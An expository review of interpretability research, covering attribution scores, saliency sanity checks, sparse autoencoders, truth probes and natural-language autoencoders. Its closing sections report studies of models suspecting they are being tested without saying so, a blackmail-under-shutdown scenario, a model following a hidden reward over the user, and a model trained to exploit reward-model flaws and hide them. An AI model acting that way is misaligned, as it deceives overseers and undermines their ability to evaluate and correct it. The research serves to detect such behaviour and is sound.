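In a small follow-up, three leading language models from mid-2025 also predicted most forces poorly. The prompt gave a few force values without identifying them as forces, so the test partly measured whether the models recognised the quantity.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the planetary model failed because of how it represented positions. Its makers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random vector, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. A linear readout of the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model could not compute distances well, let alone forces.

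Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

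Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $\vec a_t$ is its acceleration and $M$ is the sun's mass. A model given only the last few positions has to compute the acceleration. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can instead fit an ellipse and extend it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues report that models learned to represent forces when given a short stretch of the orbit and ellipses when given a long one.

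An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so a model can lack Newton's laws and still have learned something true about planets, though it cannot predict forces from the ellipse alone. However, Liu and colleagues knew which laws they wanted when they chose the restrictions, and researchers studying an unfamiliar subject would not have that advantage.

### What counts as a world model

Some of these disagreements are about definitions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure, and the Othello board fits that description well. Vafa and colleagues' taxi study uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to accept every legal sequence and no others. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that this is in general impossible to learn from examples,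 and tests only whether the moves a model chooses are always legal.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets two conditions for a world model. The network's computation must pass through a representation of the world, and that representation must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into a position on a floor plan and steers by that position, even though the floor plan leaves out almost everything about the room. By this standard a partial world model can be real, and the successful edits in Othello and Manhattan are evidence for one.

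*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey from outside the dispute, finds no agreed standard and notes that different tests can lead to different conclusions. It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to large language models. The taxi, Othello and planetary models each learned one narrow task from scratch, whereas a chatbot learns from text on nearly every subject. That breadth may make a chatbot more likely to form general representations, or it may give it more loosely related shortcuts to rely on.

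Beckmann and colleagues suggest using separate tests of what a model can do instead of asking whether it has a world model. They followed a smaller taxi model through training and found that it learned which moves were legal and which direction the destination was in before it could reliably tell intersections apart.

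## Attribution scores and dictionaries of features

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, such as a taxi's position. Attribution methods, which score the parts of an input, and feature dictionaries, which break activations down into learned items, don't require that choice. They can find things nobody thought to look for, but they also produce plausible results when there is nothing to find.

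### Three ways to score an input

Suppose a model computes an output $f(x)$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which might be the pixels of an image or the numbers in a word vector. The simplest score for input $i$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient can be zero for an input that matters. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input passes 0.5 and then levels off, its gradient at an input of 1 is zero, although that input is the only reason for the output. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

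$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when input $i$ switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

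$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $x_S$ has the actual values for the inputs in $S$ and baseline values for the rest. With many inputs there are far too many orders to try, so a popular method called SHAP approximates the result.

The product $x_1 x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ give $x_1$ the same attribution score at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). For the product, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the line, and the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 0.5. For the average, the gradient is 0.5 everywhere, so the integral is also 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.5 for both functions too. Switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the product by 0 if $x_1$ is switched first and by 1 if it is switched second, for a mean of 0.5.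 It changes the average by 0.5 in either order.

| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, each input | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output after setting $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the inputs were two symptoms and the output was a model's confidence in a diagnosis, the first model would be confident only when both symptoms were present, while the second would have half its full confidence with either one alone. A doctor could not tell these models apart from their integrated gradients or Shapley values.

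### What the scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that the problem affects any method that is complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. A linear method, applied to a weighted sum of two functions, gives the same weighted sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties, which people usually consider strengths. The theorem shows that for any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for instance whether raising $x_1$ a little would raise the output.

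A function of one input shows why. Let $f(x_1) = x_1$, with an actual input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. If we change the function below 0.9 so that it outputs 1 at the baseline, the score becomes $1 - 1 = 0$, even though the function is unchanged near the actual input and its output there still rises with $x_1$. If it outputs 3 at the baseline instead, the score is −2. A flexible model can take any value at the baseline, so any behaviour near the input is compatible with a positive, zero or negative score. With several inputs, linearity lets us shift each score separately by adding a function of that input alone.

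This result concerns the worst case, so scores may still be informative for many trained networks, but a user can't count on that without knowing more about the network. Scores are reliable in a linear model, where the weights determine both the scores and the response to any change. The gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right answer for very small changes by definition. For larger changes, a researcher can change the input and run the model again. One extra run, with $x_1$ set to 0, was enough to distinguish the product from the average.

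Even a score that correctly describes a model can mislead someone about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give weight to inputs with no statistical link to what the model predicts. For example, a forehead thermometer's reading might combine the patient's fever with the warmth of the room, while a second sensor measures only the room. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. Room temperature is unrelated to who has a fever, but it gets a nonzero score because the model uses it to correct the thermometer. That score doesn't mean the model has learned that fevers are more common in warm rooms.

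Scores can also differ between models that are equally good at a task. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained classifiers of heart traces on the same data from different random starting weights, and the attribution maps had an average correlation of only about 0.52. The classifiers may have relied on different parts of the trace. If so, each map could be right about its own model, but a single map would not reliably show which part of a heartbeat indicates disease.

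### Maps that survive scrambled weights

For image classifiers, researchers usually draw the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels are bright. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

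Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. Its maps barely changed, even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which depends only on the image. A map that traces a bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", whatever the network has learned.

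Integrated gradients were harder to judge. The bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. But the signs of the scores changed much sooner. They show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, and they became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. Someone looking only at the brightness of the map would have missed this.

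Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit.

Two later papers dispute what the randomisation test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result depends on the choice of images. A standard digit image contains only the digit, so a method may highlight it for both a random network and a trained one, and for the trained one that is correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, photographs of an espresso and a baboon appeared side by side, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso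 for the trained one. Ordinary gradients also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of pure noise passes these checks easily, because two independent noise maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success may come from the noise. Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the map should ignore the lake whether or not the upper layers are random. In a different test, they blurred parts of the image in order of attribution score and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. Guided Backprop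 did clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients.

These objections make the test a poor way to rank methods, but they don't remove the original problem. The argument about lower layers can't explain why Guided Backprop maps stayed the same when all the layers were random. A map that looks the same with and without training is not evidence of what the network learned, even if the same method works well on other images.

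### Cues that nobody was looking for

People use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use by deliberately training such models. For example, they added a hospital's tag to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty, then trained a network to estimate age from hand X-rays. They counted a network as relying on a cue like this only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time.

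When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged X-rays, the maps highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81. But maps of a network that ignored the tag also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods detected it reliably.

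They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who hadn't been warned about spurious cues gave faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanations and 3 when they saw any of three kinds. The explanations seem to have made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among people who had been warned, the median was still 3 with saliency maps. It fell to 2 only with a method that measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the user names, which requires the user to suspect the right concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

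### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Scores for inputs leave out what a model computes on the way to its output. The individual numbers in an activation are also hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions. They turn an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuild the activation from that list:

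$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is a sum of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in $z$, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\right]$$

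The first term is large when the rebuilt activation differs from the original, and the second is large when many features are strongly active. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest numbers in $z$.

Neither term depends on what the model does with the activation. Suppose a model uses the direction (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "round", and most of the training text is about things that are both. A dictionary with separate features rebuilds the activation (1, 1) by giving each feature a strength of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature of length one that points halfway between them needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training may therefore produce a "red and round" feature even though the model treats the two properties separately.

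The features also have no names when training ends. Dictionaries contain tens of thousands of them or more, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The model reads passages in which a feature was active and proposes a description, such as "legal terminology". To score the description, researchers mark tokens in other passages and ask a language model which passages have the right tokens marked. The score is often an AUROC. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active, but not necessarily that the original model uses the feature.

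### Random models and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built dictionaries for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies of them with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies and the trained models had similar description scores. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared.

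Features from random networks may score well because a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, as the random encoders in probing experiments do. A dictionary can therefore learn a feature for "the" or "Monday", and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The description scores didn't reflect this difference. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned an abstract concept, unless the feature also responds to different words for the same thing.

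Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each, along with three restricted versions. The first kept random feature directions throughout training. The second kept the random weights that largely determine when each feature is active. The third could adjust the feature directions, but only close to their random starting points. The table compares the paper's scores for ordinary and restricted dictionaries; higher is better.

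| Test | Ordinary training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These dictionaries were not fully random, because each version could still learn something. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. That component may be large enough to carry a good deal of information. But the results show that a high score on these tests doesn't establish that training has found the model's own features.

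To test this directly, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest numbers, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the failure isn't inevitable. Rare features are probably the ones that matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour, and good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains them.

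### Dictionaries and plain probes

If a dictionary separates a model's concepts, a probe that reads a few of its features should do well. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a common way to build such a probe. The researcher picks the $k$ features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a linear probe on the strengths of those features alone.

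In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets and found little advantage for the dictionaries. Some of the dictionary probes used the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that their apparent advantage shrank when they were compared with ordinary probes that could also draw on the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a newer dictionary design that beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on them across the same 113 datasets.

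A dictionary can make a probe easier to inspect, even if the probe becomes less accurate. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was less accurate with dictionary features than with raw activations. But the dictionary probe put nearly all its weight on a handful of features, which a researcher can inspect one by one, whereas the raw-activation probe spread its weight over thousands of numbers. Inspecting the features could help a researcher notice, for example, that a supposed truth probe depends on negation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that dictionaries can outperform simple baselines at changing a model's behaviour, and they may be more useful for this than for reading its activations.

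### The features behind a truth probe

A natural way to interpret a probe is to look up the dictionary features that point in nearly the same direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether those features account for the probe's effect on the output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively, and used a published probe for the truth of a statement and a dictionary of 16,384 features. They first deleted the probe's whole direction from the activations at layer 20, which switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18.1% of statements, so the direction had some influence on the output.

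They then deleted sets of 16 features chosen in different ways. The table gives averages over five runs. Two figures come from a separate batch of runs, in which deleting the features closest to the probe changed 6.1% of answers.

| What they deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 features high on both closeness and the gradient of the output | 12.1% |
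| 16 features with the highest gradient (separate batch) | 5.4% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score (separate batch) | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features closest to the probe did poorly because closeness ignores how active a feature is. If feature $j$ has direction $d_j$ and strength $z_j$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

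A feature with a closeness $w \cdot d_j$ of 0.5 contributes nothing when its strength is zero, while one with a closeness of 0.1 and a strength of 20 contributes 2. Choosing features by their contribution recovered nearly all of the effect of deleting the direction, so the probe did contain the relevant information. A researcher who had named the probe after its 16 closest features would have described mostly features that had little influence on the answer.

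Deleting features didn't make the model honest. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the features in the third row from the model's activations on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary, and the dictionary rebuilt the activations imperfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals.

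### Tracing an answer from feature to feature

Attribution graphs combine the two approaches by scoring how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and used them to find the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method first builds a substitute for the model. It replaces the MLPs with a dictionary whose features take a layer's activation as input and are trained to reproduce the output of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers then copy the original model's attention patterns, which fix how information moves between tokens, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original. With the attention fixed, the features affect one another through simple weighted sums. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to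 a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows, remove the weak ones and group similar features under one label.

The error terms make the substitute's output match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Without them, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Even a substitute that gives the same output as the original may compute it differently. The researchers therefore tested their graphs on the original model. For example, when they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

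They report several other gaps. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one token and not another, which may be the crucial step in a multiple-choice question. The error terms stand for computation that the dictionary missed. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being switched off. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the published examples are a selection of its successes.

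### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers make similar mistakes when they study AI models. It argues that they should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

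The simplest alternative is that training had nothing to do with the result. A researcher picks a measure of success $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the model with random weights. The $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator counts the random copies that do at least as well as the trained model. If none of 100 copies does, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, it is 8/101, or about 0.08.

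In one example, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing would. But they weren't significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, they were significantly better only at the middle layers. The probes' accuracy at the other layers therefore isn't good evidence that training added information there. Those layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the words themselves.

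The choice of alternative determines what the test can show. To study how a small Pythia model represents places, the researchers kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Predicting the places' coordinates from the word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing the vectors through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about location beyond the word vectors. Other alternatives include partly trained models, shuffled labels and a random rotation of the activations at one layer.

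No test of this kind can show which explanation is right when several fit equally well. The product and the average both have scores of exactly 0.5, so more data would not distinguish the two functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more targeted interventions, such as setting $x_1$ to 0. It also suggests that researchers limit the explanations they will accept, for example by assuming that the function is a weighted sum, as long as they state the assumption. If several explanations still fit, as with the circuits in very small networks, researchers should report all of them.

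## Plain-language descriptions of a model's internal state

Probes return scores and dictionaries return lists of features, which a researcher still has to interpret. A verbalizer instead describes a target model's activation in a sentence, such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". That sentence looks equally plausible whether its content comes from the target model's own processing, from the text the target was reading, or from the verbalizer, which is a language model with its own knowledge.

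### From an activation to a sentence

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from the target model into a model running on a different prompt, such as a question about what the activation encodes. That model then continues the prompt as if it had computed the activation itself. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the model that receives the activations, called the verbalizer, on questions with known answers. For example, the target may have a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer has to describe the target's tone from its activations.

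Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that learns to answer arbitrary questions about activations. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If $v$ is the target's activation and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, an early layer replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

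The oracle receives only the direction of the target model's activations, rescaled to a length it can handle. Researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the activations. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce it from any text.

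### A baseline that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verbalizers report anything that a reader could not work out from the target's input. The test used six sets of questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. The verbalizers received activations from a text that named the country. A baseline, the same language model without activations, received the text and the question. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

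| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it had an attempt at each question for every layer that could receive the activation. On Llama, LIT beat the baseline on two sets of questions about athletes but did worse than it on a set about food.

A verbalizer could match the baseline by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from the activations it produced. The model rebuilt the test inputs well when it had the activations of every token at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama that read only the rebuilt texts then averaged about 0.64 on the questions, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. LIT may not work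 this way, but its score doesn't rule this out. An overseer usually has the input already, so a tool that only recovers it adds little.

### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues then taught a target model, but not the verbalizer, facts about fictional people, such as their home country and favourite food. They gave the verbalizer activations from text that named a person without stating these facts.

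When the facts matched stereotypes about the names, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, the names and the facts were both invented, and LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions even though the target had learned these facts.

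Li and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch by training a verbalizer on invented facts and giving it activations from a target model that had never seen them. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses, but LIT scored no higher in a similar test where both models had learned the facts, averaging 24%.

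Karvonen and colleagues got better results on their own version of the shuffled dataset. Their oracles averaged about 14% on three open models, compared with 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Stronger evidence comes from target models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the input. An oracle for Gemma-2-9B named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

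*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that without activations, the oracle's prompt is identical for all 20 secret words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles tested in the paper exceeded 5%. Verbalizers can therefore report something the target knows that isn't in the text, although any single answer may still have come from elsewhere.

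### Rebuilding the activation from words

Activation oracles depend on training questions whose answers researchers know, and nobody has a list of a model's real thoughts to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The two train together to minimise

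$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\|h - \bar h\|^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5 gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

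Neither formula checks whether the text is true. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "Paris" and "Rome" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. The rebuilt activations would be the same, but a human reader would get the wrong city. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any reversible rewording $\sigma$:

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

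No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Denamganaï cites a similar case, in which Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder that started out writing implausible descriptions. Its FVE reached 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a standard autoencoder, but only 0.7% of its claims seemed plausible, compared with 7.6%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their autoencoders used a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on ordinary meaning, though it may depend on only part of that meaning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed claims one at a time in descriptions from a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims,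 which is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing also did little harm to reconstruction, but masking the content words made it far worse. This suggests that the reconstruction score mostly reflects the general subject of the text and not its details.

### Confabulated details

Researchers can check a description's claims about the input by reading the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description from Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder included a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details such as names and quotations. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

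The descriptions contained many false claims, and the share of claims that were false stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes. That advice is harder to apply to claims about the model's reasoning, because all of these checks used claims about the input. The theme is also the part of a text that a verbalizer can most easily recover.

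To test whether a description affects the output, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, and Claude usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

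Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to Claude's internal state, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random direction had less effect. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

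### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. They may also suspect a test without writing it down, and then their good behaviour may not carry over to real use. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

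Nobody can check this directly, because the suspicion is by definition absent from what the model wrote. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because the question may make it notice clues it had missed, and its answer may be dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that ought to raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

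Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned a test, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. They then took the difference between activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt. Adding this direction to Claude's activations raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six.

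The first two comparisons are weaker evidence because the text also changed. A verbalizer that responded to test-like text would produce the same pattern whether or not the target suspected a test. The grading also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested. The third comparison kept the prompts fixed, so it is better evidence that the descriptions respond to the target's internal state. But the added direction may represent the topic of testing rather than the belief that a test is under way.

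The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions, since a figure of 20% does not mean the model is 20% sure.

### A fault in the training data and a hidden motive

Descriptions can be useful even when some details are wrong, if they suggest something researchers can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only apparent clue pointing to Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, the descriptions named the eventual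 language long before the reply and almost never named any other foreign language.

The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found some. In another case, attribution graphs supported the descriptions' explanation of why Claude had ignored a tool's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

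Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions could reveal a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they did well with the search alone, and the autoencoder did not help.

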